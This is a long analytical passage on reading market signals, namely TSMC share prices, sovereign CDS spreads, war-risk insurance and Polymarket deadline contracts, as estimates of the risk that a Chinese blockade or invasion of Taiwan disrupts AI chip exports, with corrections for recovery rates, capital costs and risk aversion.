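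TSMC has issued dollar bonds, so a CDS on the company is possible. It was not among DTCC's top 15 companies in March 2026, where the smallest amount outstanding was SoftBank's $2.7 billion. Oracle came first with $6.0 billion, more than five times its level a year before, probably because it has borrowed heavily to build AI data centres. Investors who want protection against trouble in AI debt therefore have a much busier market in Oracle CDS. A TSMC spread would also be a poor guide to blockade risk, because the company has more cash than debt and could keep paying its bondholders through months without exports.

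### Attacks without defaults, and defaults without attacks

CDS contracts pay out only after a committee of banks and investors confirms a "credit event". For contracts on the American government, Benzoni and colleagues list three such events: a failure to pay, a debt repudiation or moratorium, and a debt restructuring. War isn't one of them, and a government under blockade can keep paying interest, especially in a currency it prints.

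An analyst therefore has to guess how often a disruption would lead to a default. If one in ten Taiwan disruptions made South Korea default, the illustrative disruption hazard rate of 0.9% a year would add 0.09 percentage points to South Korea's yearly default rate and about 5 basis points to its spread. Doubling the risk would add about another 5 basis points. Japan's spread rose by more than that in three months, whatever the cause.

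Working backwards from the spread to the disruption rate is even less informative. If the whole 27 basis points came from the risk of a Taiwan disruption, the disruption rate would be 4.5% a year. If only one in 50 disruptions would cause a default, it would be 22%. These rates are upper bounds, and they are too high to rule out any serious forecaster's estimate.

China's spread has a more direct link to a war, because sanctions could stop China from paying foreign bondholders even if it had the money, as they did to Russia in 2022. But a quarantine that brought only mild sanctions would not stop the payments. China's property slump or its local governments' debts could also cause a default or make one look more likely.

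Spreads can still react to war scares that nobody expects to end in default. McDonald told Kurtz that "South Korea is not going to default", but in the same interview recommended CDS on Asian countries to companies such as Apple whose supply chains depend on the region. The holder of a contract can sell it at a profit once the spread has risen. Fund managers in Taiwan make a similar distinction in The Financial Express, saying that there may be no way to hedge against a war but that investors can hedge against a market fall caused by fear of one. So a sudden rise in China's spread might help confirm that a fall in TSMC's shares had a political cause, although the level of the spread is a poor measure of the chance of a disruption.

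Even changes in sovereign CDS spreads mostly reflect factors shared across countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Credit Risk?*, Longstaff, Pan, Pedersen and Singleton (2011) studied CDS on 26 governments between 2000 and 2010. A single common factor accounted for 64% of the variation in spreads. The spreads followed American shares and high-yield bonds more closely than conditions in the borrowers' own economies. On average, about a third of the spread was a risk premium.

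The 64% describes movements over time, not the share of China's spread on a given day that comes from abroad. It means that a bad week on Wall Street will usually widen Asian spreads even without news from the Taiwan Strait. Subtracting the average change in other emerging markets removes much of this effect. But a real Taiwan scare would also widen spreads in Indonesia and Brazil, so the subtraction would remove part of the Taiwan effect too. Including foreign chip shares in the TSMC regression causes the same problem.

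### How contract terms distorted the American debt-limit probability

The recovery rate in the formula depends on the contract's rules and can be far from what bondholders would recover. In January 2023 the American government reached the legal limit on its borrowing, and it risked missing payments by the summer unless Congress raised the limit. The spread on one-year CDS reached 177 basis points on 1 May, roughly two to three times its peaks during similar disputes in 2011 and 2013.

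A missed payment would probably have lasted only days and cost bondholders very little. An analyst who therefore assumed a 95% recovery rate would have calculated a 35% chance of default, compared with 3% under the usual assumption of 40% recovery.

The right recovery rate was about 55%, roughly the price of the cheapest eligible bond. After a default, the buyer of protection can hand over any eligible bond and receive its full face value, so buyers pick the cheapest. (Most contracts now settle through an auction, but its price should be close to that of the cheapest bond.) In 2023 the cheapest was a 30-year bond issued in May 2020 that paid only 1.25% interest. It traded at about $55 per $100 of face value because interest rates had risen since 2020, not because of the government's finances. A buyer of protection would have collected about $45 per $100 even if the government had paid every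 bondholder in full a week later.

Dividing 1.77% by 0.45 gives 3.9%. With a more detailed calculation, Benzoni and colleagues estimated that the default probability rose from 0.3–0.4% in 2022 to about 4% in late April 2023. MSCI's *The CDS Market's View on US Default* (2023) gives 3.9% for 3 May, using a price of about $58 for the same bond. Benzoni and colleagues estimated that the probability peaked at 6% in the 2011 dispute and 4% in the 2013 dispute, when the cheapest bonds were worth much more, so a default would have paid CDS holders less. Comparing spreads alone would have suggested that default was most likely in 2023.

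MSCI describes these contracts as partly a bet on interest rates. If the chance of default stayed at 4% and the cheapest bond lost 5% of its price, the spread would rise by about 13 basis points. Interest rates may not matter much over short periods. Long-term bond prices moved little in early 2023, and MSCI attributes almost all of that year's 146-point rise in the spread to a higher probability of default. Interest rates are more likely to distort comparisons between spreads from different years, such as South Korea's 60 basis points in 2017 and 27 in 2026.

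The distortion is largest when a borrower could pay but misses a payment for legal or political reasons. In an ordinary insolvency, all of a government's bonds tend to fall to similar prices, and their interest rates matter less. A Chinese default caused by sanctions would partly resemble the American case, although the sanctions would also push down the price of Chinese bonds.

Currency can distort the spread too. Most CDS on the US government pay in euros, so part of the spread may have reflected an expected fall in the dollar after a default. CDS on Japan usually pay in dollars although the government borrows in yen, so using them to track Taiwan risk raises the same problem.

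The market for American CDS was also very thin until the dispute began. Investors traded no contracts in most weeks of late 2022, but traded 178 in the last full week of May 2023. Benzoni and colleagues warn that their probability estimates probably reflect the views of a small group of specialists, and are probably higher than the real-world probability because they are risk-neutral.

One-year protection normally costs less than five-year protection, but in early 2023 one-year protection on US debt cost more because investors feared a default within months. The day after Congress passed a deal, the one-year spread was down to about 10 basis points and the five-year spread was about 35. If China's one-year spread rose above its five-year spread, that would be a sign that investors feared trouble soon, which would be useful in judging the risk to Taiwan.

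### War-risk insurance on ships and cargo

Ordinary marine policies exclude war, so shipowners buy separate war-risk cover. An annual war-risk policy covers most of the world for a small premium. Before a ship enters a dangerous area, its owner must notify the insurer and usually pay an additional premium, a percentage of the ship's value, for about seven days of cover. The Joint War Committee, a group of London insurance underwriters, publishes the list of these areas. Its lists in 2025 included parts of the Red Sea and the Black Sea but not the waters around Taiwan.

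Adding Taiwan to the list would show that underwriters had become worried, but it would not quantify the danger. Each insurer sets its own additional premium. If, purely for illustration, insurers charged 0.05% of a ship's value for a week in Taiwanese waters, or $50,000 for a ship worth $100 million, compounding that rate over 52 weeks would give 2.6%. That figure is an upper limit on the chance that one ship would be destroyed or seized if it stayed there all year, and could easily be misread as the yearly probability of war. It is an upper limit because the premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit.

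The risk of a disruption might be too small to see in such a premium. At a hazard rate of 0.9% a year, the chance of a disruption starting in a given week is about 0.017%. If one in five ships in the area were then lost, the fair charge for this risk would be about $3,500 on a $100 million ship. A few stray drones or a dispute over inspections could easily justify a larger charge.

Three common terms in London war policies widen the gap between the premium and the risk to chips:

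- The insurer can cancel on short notice, traditionally seven days, and then offer cover again at a new price.
- Cover ends automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. The premium therefore includes almost nothing for a long war between American and Chinese forces.
- A ship that a foreign power detains normally counts as lost only after 12 months, although owners can negotiate a shorter period. A four-month blockade could trap a ship in port without making it a total loss.

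Because of the cancellation clause, an annual policy is in effect a series of short ones. Suppose underwriters see a 10% chance of a blockade within five years but expect at least two weeks of visible preparations. Until the preparations begin, the chance of a blockade in the next seven days is close to zero, so underwriters can sell cover cheaply. Once they see ships gathering, they can cancel and charge many times more. (They would charge more from the start if they expected less warning, for instance because they shared the Institute for the Study of War's view of China's patrols.) Cover can therefore be cheap today even if the five-year risk is high, and a jump in premiums during a crisis is weak evidence about the risk in 2030. A five-year CDS is different because its seller cannot cancel the contract when the risk rises.

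Cargo insurance is no better a measure of the risk that matters for AI. Accelerators usually leave Taiwan by air, and war cover on cargo generally applies only while the goods are on board a ship or aircraft, so chips stuck in a warehouse because the airport has closed would not normally lead to a claim.

### Insurance on factories and investments

Owners of factories and offices can buy political-violence insurance, which covers physical damage from events such as riots, terrorism and, in broader policies, war. Policies usually last a year. Their prices can be read much like a CDS spread, with expected damage in place of the loss on a bond. Suppose a policy costs 0.5% of the insured amount each year and an invasion would destroy half of that amount on average. Dividing 0.5% by one half gives a hazard rate of 1% a year. But if half of the premium goes to commissions, expenses and the cost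 of capital, the rate is only 0.5%.

Insuring Taiwan carries an unusually high cost of capital because one invasion could produce claims on every policy on the island at once. Insurers therefore limit how much cover they sell in any one country. When an insurer reaches its limit, it may charge the next customer much more or refuse to quote, even if nobody has changed their view of China's intentions. One advanced chip plant can cost around $20 billion, far more than this market would normally insure on a single site.

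A blockade that left every building intact would produce few claims for physical damage. Trade-disruption insurance, a small specialist product, is closer to what an AI forecaster needs because it can pay for income lost to an embargo or a closed port without property damage. Some political-risk policies, which protect foreign investors against confiscation, also run for several years without letting the insurer cancel, so their prices have to allow for risks that are years away. But brokers negotiate both kinds of policy privately, and their prices depend on the customer, the exclusions and the waiting period before a claim. An analyst would need the full policy wording to convert a quote into a probability.

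## Reading prediction markets with several deadlines

Prediction markets avoid some of the problems of default swaps and insurance quotes. Their prices are public, and the contracts pay on Chinese action itself, so converting a price into a probability requires no guess about recovery rates or losses to TSMC's shareholders. The main market for Taiwan contracts is Polymarket, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain. It often lists the same question with several deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls such a set of contracts a deadline ladder. In principle, a ladder gives a separate yearly risk for each period between deadlines. But most of the Taiwan contracts trade thinly, they pay on events that differ from a disruption, and they tie up money for so long that a price can be nearly twice the probability.

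### What counts as an invasion or a blockade

Each Polymarket contract has Yes shares, which pay $1 if the event happens by the deadline, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. After the event or the deadline, someone proposes an outcome, and anyone may dispute it. Holders of a digital token called UMA settle disputes by vote, so the wording of the rules matters a great deal.

The invasion contracts pay if China "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan's territory, according to the rules in Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page from a site that tracks Polymarket. The offensive doesn't have to succeed or reach the main island. The rules cover every inhabited island under Taiwan's administration, but not uninhabited ones. The contracts would therefore pay in full for a landing on Kinmen, a few kilometres from the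 Chinese coast, even if no chip plant was affected. An attack on Pratas Island, which has a garrison but no permanent civilian population, could cause a dispute over whether the island counts as inhabited.

A blockade contract pays if China uses or threatens force to stop normal foreign commercial traffic at the main island's principal ports or airports for at least 24 hours. Orrery's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* excludes military drills that turn nobody away, customs delays, inspection of a single ship, incidents confined to small islands, and cases where shipowners choose to stay away when China is not enforcing a closure.

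| Hypothetical event | Invasion contract | Blockade contract | Disruption of chip exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China lands on the main island and exports stop for a year | Yes | Almost certainly yes | Yes |
| China seizes Kinmen and chips keep leaving Taiwan | Yes | No | No |
| China's navy closes the ports and airports for two days | No | Yes | No |
| China's navy closes them for four months | No | Yes | Yes |
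| Coast guard inspections delay fuel tankers until chip plants lose power for months | No | Probably no | Yes |
| China declares no-sail zones without enforcing them, and shipowners stay away for months | No | No | Possibly |

The last two rows are the most worrying for an AI forecaster. They resemble the quarantine that CSIS considers more likely than a blockade, and the no-sail zones that the Institute for the Study of War thinks could deter much commercial traffic. Either could cause a fuel shortage that stops chip production without either contract paying out. But a quarantine that turned most foreign ships away by force would count as a blockade, whichever Chinese agency carried it out.

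Polymarket also has a contract on a military clash between China and Taiwan, but it would not cover the most likely kind of collision in the current patrols. According to Struct's *china x taiwan military clash by december 31*, the rules count China's coast guard as military, but not Taiwan's. Ramming counts only if one military ship badly damages or sinks another, so a Chinese cutter that holed a Taiwanese coast guard ship would not trigger a payout under that clause.

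Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had no invasion contract in late April 2026, according to The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026). Its nearest equivalent pays if the US State Department issues a Level 4 travel advisory ("Do not travel", as Coinrithm explains) for the whole of Taiwan. In mid-May 2026 the contract stood at 15% for an advisory before January 2027, 36% before January 2028 and 50% before January 2030, according to Solflare's *Will the US issue a Level 4 travel advisory for Taiwan?*. Nearly any blockade or invasion of the main island would bring such an advisory, but so might a war scare that ended peacefully. The 36% is therefore a very loose upper limit on the chance of a blockade or invasion before January 2028.

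American exchanges may eventually list a closer contract. On 4 December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates them, replaced blanket bans on certain event contracts with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The rule covers contracts on war, among other subjects. The commission has 90 days to review a contract and can still block it, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

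### How much money is behind the prices

Some contracts trade far more than others. The prices and volumes below come from Orrery's two pages and from two pages on Struct, another tracking site: *will china invade taiwan in 2025* and *Will China blockade Taiwan by June 30?*.

| Polymarket contract | Price of a Yes share | Date of price | Volume to that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by 31 December 2026 | 7 cents | Mid-June 2026 | $73.3 million |
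| Invasion by 31 December 2027 | 13 cents | 29 July 2026 | $2.3 million |
| Blockade by 30 June 2026 | 3 cents | Mid-May 2026 | About $1 million |
| Blockade by 31 December 2026 | 9 cents | 30 May 2026 | $537 |

The blockade price of 9 cents is very weak evidence, because people had traded only $537 of the contract since it opened. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell was 2 cents, so the implied probability could have been 8% or 10% before any other correction. By mid-June the contract had fallen to 7 cents, the same as the invasion contract for the same deadline. Traders comparing the two would probably have priced the blockade contract higher, because an invasion of the main island would almost always close its ports.

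The $73.3 million volume may overstate how much money traders put at stake. Some counts of volume value every share at the $1 it might pay, as Fan and colleagues do, so buying 1,000 shares at 7 cents adds $1,000 to the total although the buyer spends only $70. The Sharp Take gave a volume of just over $23 million for the same contract in late April, and different counting methods may account for part of the gap. Some trades are wash trades, in which linked accounts trade with each other without changing their overall positions. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades, and removed them because they can move a price without adding information.

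### From a ladder to yearly rates

An invasion by June is also an invasion by December of the same year, so a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. Fan and colleagues enforce this rule with a method called isotonic regression, which replaces prices in the wrong order with their average. If a June contract cost 8 cents and a December contract 6 cents, both would become 7 cents. They leave out contracts that have not traded in the previous three days. The correction is usually small, since a later contract was more than 2 cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of days in the sets of contracts they studied.

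They then split the corrected prices into the probability that the event happens at all before the last deadline, π, and the probability that it happens by an earlier date *d* if it happens at all, *G*(*d*):

probability by date *d* = π × *G*(*d*)

On 28 May 2026 Polymarket's invasion contracts stood at 3% for 30 September 2026, 13% for 30 June 2027 and 16% for 31 December 2027. These prices already rise with the deadline, so the regression does not change them, and π is 16%. Dividing the other two prices by 16% gives the chance that China would invade by each earlier deadline if it invaded by the end of 2027: 19% by September 2026 and 81% by June 2027.

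For each period, an analyst divides the chance of no invasion before the period ends by the chance of no invasion before it starts. For the middle period this is 0.87 / 0.97, or 0.897, which leaves a 10.3% chance of invasion in those nine months if none has happened before. The formula for *h* then converts each period's chance of invasion into a yearly rate.

| Period | Chance of invasion, if none has happened before | Yearly rate |
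|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 30 September 2026 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| 1 October 2026 to 30 June 2027 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 July to 31 December 2027 | 3.4% | 6.7% |

(The continuous form of the formula gives 9%, 15% and 7%.)

A constant risk of 11% a year would give 3.9%, 12.0% and 17.0%, each within about a cent of the actual price. Small pricing errors are therefore a much simpler explanation for the differences between periods than changes in the risk traders expected. Taken literally, the prices would mean that traders expected the risk to rise by more than half in October 2026 and then halve the following July. Weather in the strait might explain some seasonal variation, but it is hard to see why the risk would halve just before Taiwan's January 2028 elections.

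An error of one cent matters this much because each rate depends on the difference between two prices. If the June and December 2027 prices could each be off by a cent, the rate for the second half of 2027 could be anything from 2% to 11%. Errors of that size are likely. On 29 July the end-2027 contract fell a cent in 24 hours, on trading of just $16,400.

Professional traders would normally remove such kinks, but here they have little reason to. Suppose a trader thought the chance of an invasion in the second half of 2027 was 6%, double the 3-point gap between the two prices. They could buy a December 2027 Yes share for 16 cents and a June 2027 No share for 87 cents. The pair costs $1.03 and pays $2 if China invades between the two deadlines and $1 otherwise, so the trader's expected payout is $1.06. They would tie up about a dollar for 13 months to earn an expected 3 cents, which might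 be less than a savings account would pay.

The kinks were larger a month earlier. The Sharp Take lists late-April invasion prices of 2% for the June 2026 deadline, 7% for September, 7.5% for December and 11.5% for the end of 2027. The implied yearly rates for the successive periods ending at those deadlines are roughly 11%, 19%, 2% and 4%. One stale September price could account for most of the drop from 19% to 2%.

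Calculating one average rate from the last deadline is therefore safer. A 16% chance over the 19 months from 28 May is equivalent to 10.4% a year. Ignoring the earlier deadlines loses little information, since Fan and colleagues found that Polymarket's prices held far less information about when events would happen than about whether they would. The prices for all the deadlines are still useful for estimating the chance of invasion by dates between them. Assuming a constant daily risk from October 2026 to June 2027, the May prices imply a 6.5% chance of invasion by the end of 2026. That is close to the 7% at which the much busier end-2026 contract traded in mid-June.

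By 29 July the end-2027 contract had fallen to 13 cents, which implies a yearly risk of 9.3%. Part of that fall happened because two months had passed without an invasion. For the same reason, the contract would have stood at about 10 cents on 5 December 2026 if traders' view of the yearly risk had not changed since July. A price well above that, even one below July's 13 cents, would mean that traders had become more worried, perhaps because of the coast guard patrols.

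News reports often miss this effect. During China's live-fire drills in December 2025, Benzinga (2025) reported that the chance of a blockade by June 2026 had fallen to 10%, from a peak of 24% on 18 October. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, the passage of time alone would have lowered the chance to about 18%. The other 8 points of the fall reflect a change of opinion or noise.

### The cost of tied-up money

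A trader who sees no chance of an invasion before 2028 can buy No shares, but has to wait until the deadline to collect the profit. On 28 May a No share cost about 84 cents and would pay $1 after 19 months if there was no invasion. Traders who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would want their 84 cents to grow by 8.1% over that time, so they would buy only if they expected an average payout of at least 90.8 cents, which means they thought the probability of an invasion was at most 9.2%.

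Buyers of Yes shares face the same cost. They pay 16 cents and want an average payout of at least 17.3 cents, so they buy only if they think the probability is above 17.3%. Someone who believes it is 12% has no reason to trade on either side. With a required return of *r* a year and *T* years to the deadline, the price is therefore consistent with any probability in this range:

1 − (1 − price) × (1 + *r*)^*T* ≤ probability ≤ price × (1 + *r*)^*T*

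The May price is consistent with a probability of 9% to 17%, or 5.9% to 11.2% a year. The July price of 13 cents, with 17 months left, is consistent with 6.7% to 13.9%, or 4.8% to 10.0% a year. The uncertainty is mostly below the price because a No share ties up far more money than a Yes share.

Even if everyone agreed that an invasion was impossible, the 19-month contract could stay at 7.5 cents, because buying No shares at 92.5 cents would earn only 5% a year. If the contracts for every deadline were priced this way, their prices would match those for a constant invasion risk of 4.8% a year. Checking that prices rise smoothly with the deadline would not reveal the error, because the interest traders forgo by holding No shares also rises smoothly.

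Traders need less compensation if the exchange pays interest on their positions. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a reward of 4% a year for holding shares in selected long-running markets, and it can change both the rate and the list of eligible markets. If a Taiwan contract earned the full 4%, traders who required 5% would need only about 1% a year from the price. The lower limit for the May price would then rise from 9% to 14.7%, narrowing the range to between 14.7% and 16.3%. An analyst therefore has to check whether the contract was on the list on the day of the price.

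The 5% is an assumption. Some traders would want more because they have to trust a blockchain exchange, a digital currency and a vote of token holders for over a year. Others expect to sell early and care mainly about next month's price.

### Long shots and average beliefs

Gamblers tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. At racetracks, bets on outsiders have historically lost a larger share of the money staked than bets on favourites. People may overestimate small probabilities, or they may enjoy a cheap chance of a large win. On an exchange, sceptics can push the price down by buying No shares, but when a Yes share trades at 3 cents, they have to risk 97 cents to win 3, and the bid-ask spread reduces that profit.

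This bias would make most Taiwan prices too high, but part of it is the cost of tying up money until a contract settles. An analyst who has already corrected for a 5% return would count that cost twice by also applying a long-shot discount taken from long-dated contracts. The full discount from short-lived bets on horses or football can be added without double counting, because it corrects for something different.

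There is also evidence that long shots can be underpriced. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis 2026) reports that large bets on unlikely war outcomes at Polymarket have won 52% of the time, possibly because some bettors had classified information. Far fewer of these bets should have won if the outcomes were as unlikely as their prices implied. But large bets are a small and unusual selection of trades, so their success does not show that the average long shot is underpriced. It also isn't clear that anyone who knew of a Chinese invasion plan would risk betting on a public blockchain.

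Even without these biases, a price can differ from traders' average belief. In 2006 the economist Charles Manski considered traders who stake a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, however slightly. At a price of 16%, their average belief could be anywhere from 3% to 29%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, two of the three economists behind the Iraq study, responded that year in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. They pointed out that real traders bet more when they see a larger advantage. In their simplest model, a given percentage gain matters equally to rich and poor traders (economists call this log utility). A trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *b* then buys this many Yes shares:

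*w* × (*b* − price) / [price × (1 − price)]

A negative number means buying No shares. Purchases of Yes and No shares balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs. If wealth is unrelated to belief, this equals the ordinary average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was usually close to the average belief under other plausible assumptions too.

The weighting could matter for Taiwan. If people with nine-tenths of the money believe the chance of an invasion is 10% and people with the other tenth believe it is 70%, the price is 16%. A few alarmed traders can therefore raise the price well above what the people with most of the money believe, and readers can't tell from the price alone whether those traders know something or are wrong.

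### Forecasts without money at stake

Forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, where users submit probabilities and build up a record of accuracy, don't need to be corrected for tied-up money. The same is true of forecasts from panels like those of Good Judgment, a company that recruits people with strong forecasting records. Manifold is a partial exception because its users bet play money, which they cannot use elsewhere while it is in a long-dated market. The weakness of all three is that forecasters lose little when they are wrong.

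The table converts several forecasts to yearly rates. The figures for Metaculus, the expert surveys and US intelligence come from The Sharp Take, which is not a strong source. It doesn't identify the individual surveys, and it wrongly suggests that a declared blockade would count under Polymarket's invasion contract.

| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
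| Polymarket, 29 July 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | To end of 2027 | 13% | 9.3% |
| The same price if traders require 5% a year | Same | Same | 6.7–13.9% | 4.8–10.0% |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Invasion | "By 2030" | 13–18% | About 3–5% |
| Surveys of China experts | Invasion | "2027 window", read as to end of 2027 | 5–25% | About 3–16% |
| US intelligence agencies, March 2026 | Invasion | By 2027 | None given (leaders "do not plan" one) | None given |
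| Continuum Economics, summer 2026 | Blockade or invasion | 2027–28 | 5–10% | 2.5–5.1% |
| Continuum Economics, summer 2026 | Full quarantine | 2027–28 | 20% | 10.6% |

Polymarket's 7.5% for the last eight months of 2026 is equivalent to about 11% a year, at least twice the Metaculus rate, although The Sharp Take describes the two forecasts as similar in yearly terms. The cost of tied-up money could explain most of the difference, since the low end of the corrected range for July is 4.8%. Outlying islands could explain some of the rest if Metaculus users were thinking of an attack on the main island.

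Metaculus and Continuum both imply a rate of about 3–5% a year, although they do not forecast quite the same event. Their agreement only modestly supports that rate, because forecasters can look up Polymarket's prices and read one another's work. The expert surveys range so widely that they are consistent with everything else in the table.

The intelligence assessment is harder to compare because it describes a plan and gives no probability. It is a reason to doubt that the chance of a deliberate invasion by 2027 is 10% or higher. But Chinese leaders could change their plans, and a collision between patrol ships could escalate without any plan to invade. The assessment also describes Chinese leaders as preferring coercion to force, which is consistent with Continuum's much higher figure for a quarantine.

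None of these forecasts is for a disruption. Suppose, for illustration, that the true yearly rate for Polymarket's invasion event is 5%, that a quarter of such offensives would involve only outlying islands, and that 90% of the rest would stop most chip exports for three months. Invasions would then cause disruptions at a rate of about 3.4% a year. Long blockades without a landing, and quarantines that cut off fuel, would raise that rate, but blockade prices are a poor guide to how much they would add. The busier blockade contract expired in June 2026, and the year-end one had only $537 in trades by 30 May.

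## Correcting and combining the readings

TSMC's share price implied a yearly risk of about 0.9%, and Polymarket's invasion contract implied 9.3%. The two figures cover different events, and both contain errors. Investors pay extra for protection against disasters, so prices tend to overstate the risk. But some investors ignore a war they see no way to hedge, and Taiwan's government supports share prices, so prices can also understate it.

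### From the risk-neutral to the real-world probability

Suppose investors value an extra dollar *m* times as much after a disruption as they would without one. A contract that pays $1 after a disruption is then worth an amount proportional to *p* × *m*, and a contract that pays $1 if there is no disruption is worth an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. Owning both guarantees a dollar, so the risk-neutral probability is the first contract's share of their combined value:

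*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *m*(1 − *q*))

When *q* is small, this is close to dividing it by *m*.

To estimate *m*, economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they have less to spend. A number called relative risk aversion, γ, sets how much more:

*m* = (1 − fall in consumption)^(−γ)

With a 10% fall in consumption and a risk aversion of 4, *m* is 0.9^(−4), or 1.52, and a *q* of 7% becomes a *p* of 4.7%. With a risk aversion of 10, *m* is 2.87 and *p* is 2.6%. Longstaff and colleagues found that about a third of the average sovereign CDS spread was a risk premium. This points to the lower *m*, since removing a third of a spread divides it by 1.5.

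Research on rare disasters also supports a risk aversion nearer 4. Shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, and models that include only ordinary recessions can explain this gap only with a very high risk aversion. Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* added a small chance of an economic collapse, based on events such as the two world wars and the Great Depression, and found that it explained much of the gap. Barro and Ursua's *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011) used long-run data on consumption in 28 countries and output in 40, and found that disasters of the sizes in those data could explain the average extra return on shares with a reasonable level of risk aversion. Models of this kind typically use values of about 3 to 4. An analyst who assumes a risk aversion of 10 and then adds a disaster may be counting the fear of disasters twice.

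*Geopolitical Risk and Stock Returns* (2025) offers more direct evidence that investors demand a premium for geopolitical risk. It measures that risk with an index built from *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 1984 and 2025. When the index was high, later share returns tended to be high in the United States and globally. The shares most exposed to geopolitical risk also earned more than other risk factors could explain. But the index also covers trade wars, so the result does not give a value of *m* for Taiwan.

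### What a Taiwan war would cost

The 10% fall in the example is close to published estimates of the damage from a war. In January 2024, Bloomberg's economists put the cost at around $10 trillion, or about 10% of world output, as reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Bloomberg Economics (2026) now estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, and that a blockade would cost 5.3%.

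These estimates add up losses from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets. In the war scenario, all trade between the United States and China stops. Output of advanced electronics at factories outside China falls by 75%, and output in other industries that use chips falls by 65%. The blockade scenario has smaller shortages and 50% tariffs between the two countries.

The table converts these losses into *m*, treating the fall in output as a fall in consumption. The last two columns give the real-world probability when *q* is 7%.

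| Scenario and economy | First-year fall in output | *m* with risk aversion of 4 | *p* with risk aversion of 4 | *p* with risk aversion of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, United States | 3.2% | 1.14 | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Blockade, world | 5.3% | 1.24 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| War, United States | 6.6% | 1.31 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| War, world | 9.6% | 1.50 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| War, world, if all chip-dependent production stopped | 15% (Bloomberg Economics gives "exceed 15%") | 1.92 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
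| War, Taiwan | 40% | 7.72 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

Bloomberg Economics assumed for simplicity that both main scenarios last a year, but it expects a real blockade to end much sooner. If a four-month blockade cost a third as much as a year-long one, *m* would be only 1.07 and *p* would be 6.5%. Households can also draw on savings, so their spending may fall by less than output.

Investors, however, could lose far more than the average household. Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* cites models from BCA Research in which American shares fall 40% in a full conflict and 10% in a blockade. Someone who lived entirely off shares and cut spending by 40% would have an *m* of 7.72, the same as the average Taiwanese household in the table. Bloomberg Economics warns that its model may understate the financial damage because so much of the market depends on optimism about AI.

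An *m* of about 1.5 is a reasonable middle value for a war, but it's probably too high for a short blockade. It may also be wrong for the investors who set a particular asset's price. Taiwanese savers, for instance, would lose their income and their investments in the same war. According to the model, they should buy TSMC's shares only at a very low price, yet they bought heavily in 2026. Either they think a war is extremely unlikely or they don't consider it when they invest.

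### Hedges that might not pay

A contract's price also depends on whether the buyer expects to collect. If *a* is the chance that a contract pays in full after a disruption, its price is roughly *q* × *a*, so an analyst divides the price by *a* to recover *q*. Suppose a contract costs 7 cents and buyers think they have a two-thirds chance of collecting. Then *q* is 10.5%, and an *m* of 1.52 brings *p* down to 7.1%, so the two corrections almost cancel out.

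Reuters asked investors about this problem for a May 2025 article, republished by Metrobank Wealth Insights. Mukesh Dave, chief investment officer of Aravali Asset Management in Singapore, said of an invasion, "You can't settle any trades, the currency might disappear altogether." He saw only two options, carrying on as usual or staying away. Steve Lawrence of Balfour Capital Group also saw a choice between staying invested through extreme swings and getting out quickly. Rich Nuzum of Mercer, which advises pension funds, said clients who had studied the risk had concluded that diversification was the best option.

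Investors who carry on as usual will not sell when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 3%. As a rough illustration, suppose that a third of the money in TSMC ignores war risk and that the share price reflects the average view. The Taiwan discount would then be two-thirds of what it should be. Correcting for this would raise the early December 2026 discount from 14.6% to 21.9%, and the hazard rate from 0.9% to 1.5% a year.

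Investors who stay away have the opposite effect, because weaker demand lowers share prices. Foreigners had withdrawn nearly $11 billion from Taiwanese shares in 2025 by the time of the interviews, but much of this selling reflected concerns about tariffs and the economy. Li Fang-kuo, chair of the investment advisory unit at the Taiwanese group Uni-President, thought that foreigners were misreading the risk of war and that tariffs were the main issue. The interviews are good evidence that professionals doubt their hedges, but there are too few of them to show how much money is invested without regard to the risk.

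The chance of collecting also differs between contracts. Options on TSMC's ADRs trade in New York, so they could still pay if the Taipei exchange closed, unless sanctions or a suspension froze the ADRs. Polymarket's traders have to rely on the platform and its token holders. Investors who buy protection from a Taiwanese bank or broker are the most exposed, because a war could ruin the seller.

### State support and limits on trading

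Taiwan's government often steps in when share prices fall sharply. Its National Financial Stabilization Fund earned an 81% return on shares it bought between 9 April 2025 and 12 January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan stabilization fund nets 81% return from latest market intervention* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC helps stabilization fund net NT$7.7 billion in market intervention* (2026) puts the profit at about NT$7.7 billion ($239 million), part of it from trading in TSMC. If both figures cover the same purchases, the fund spent about $300 million, less than 1% of the more than $45 billion of Taiwanese shares that foreigners sold between the start of October and early November 2026.

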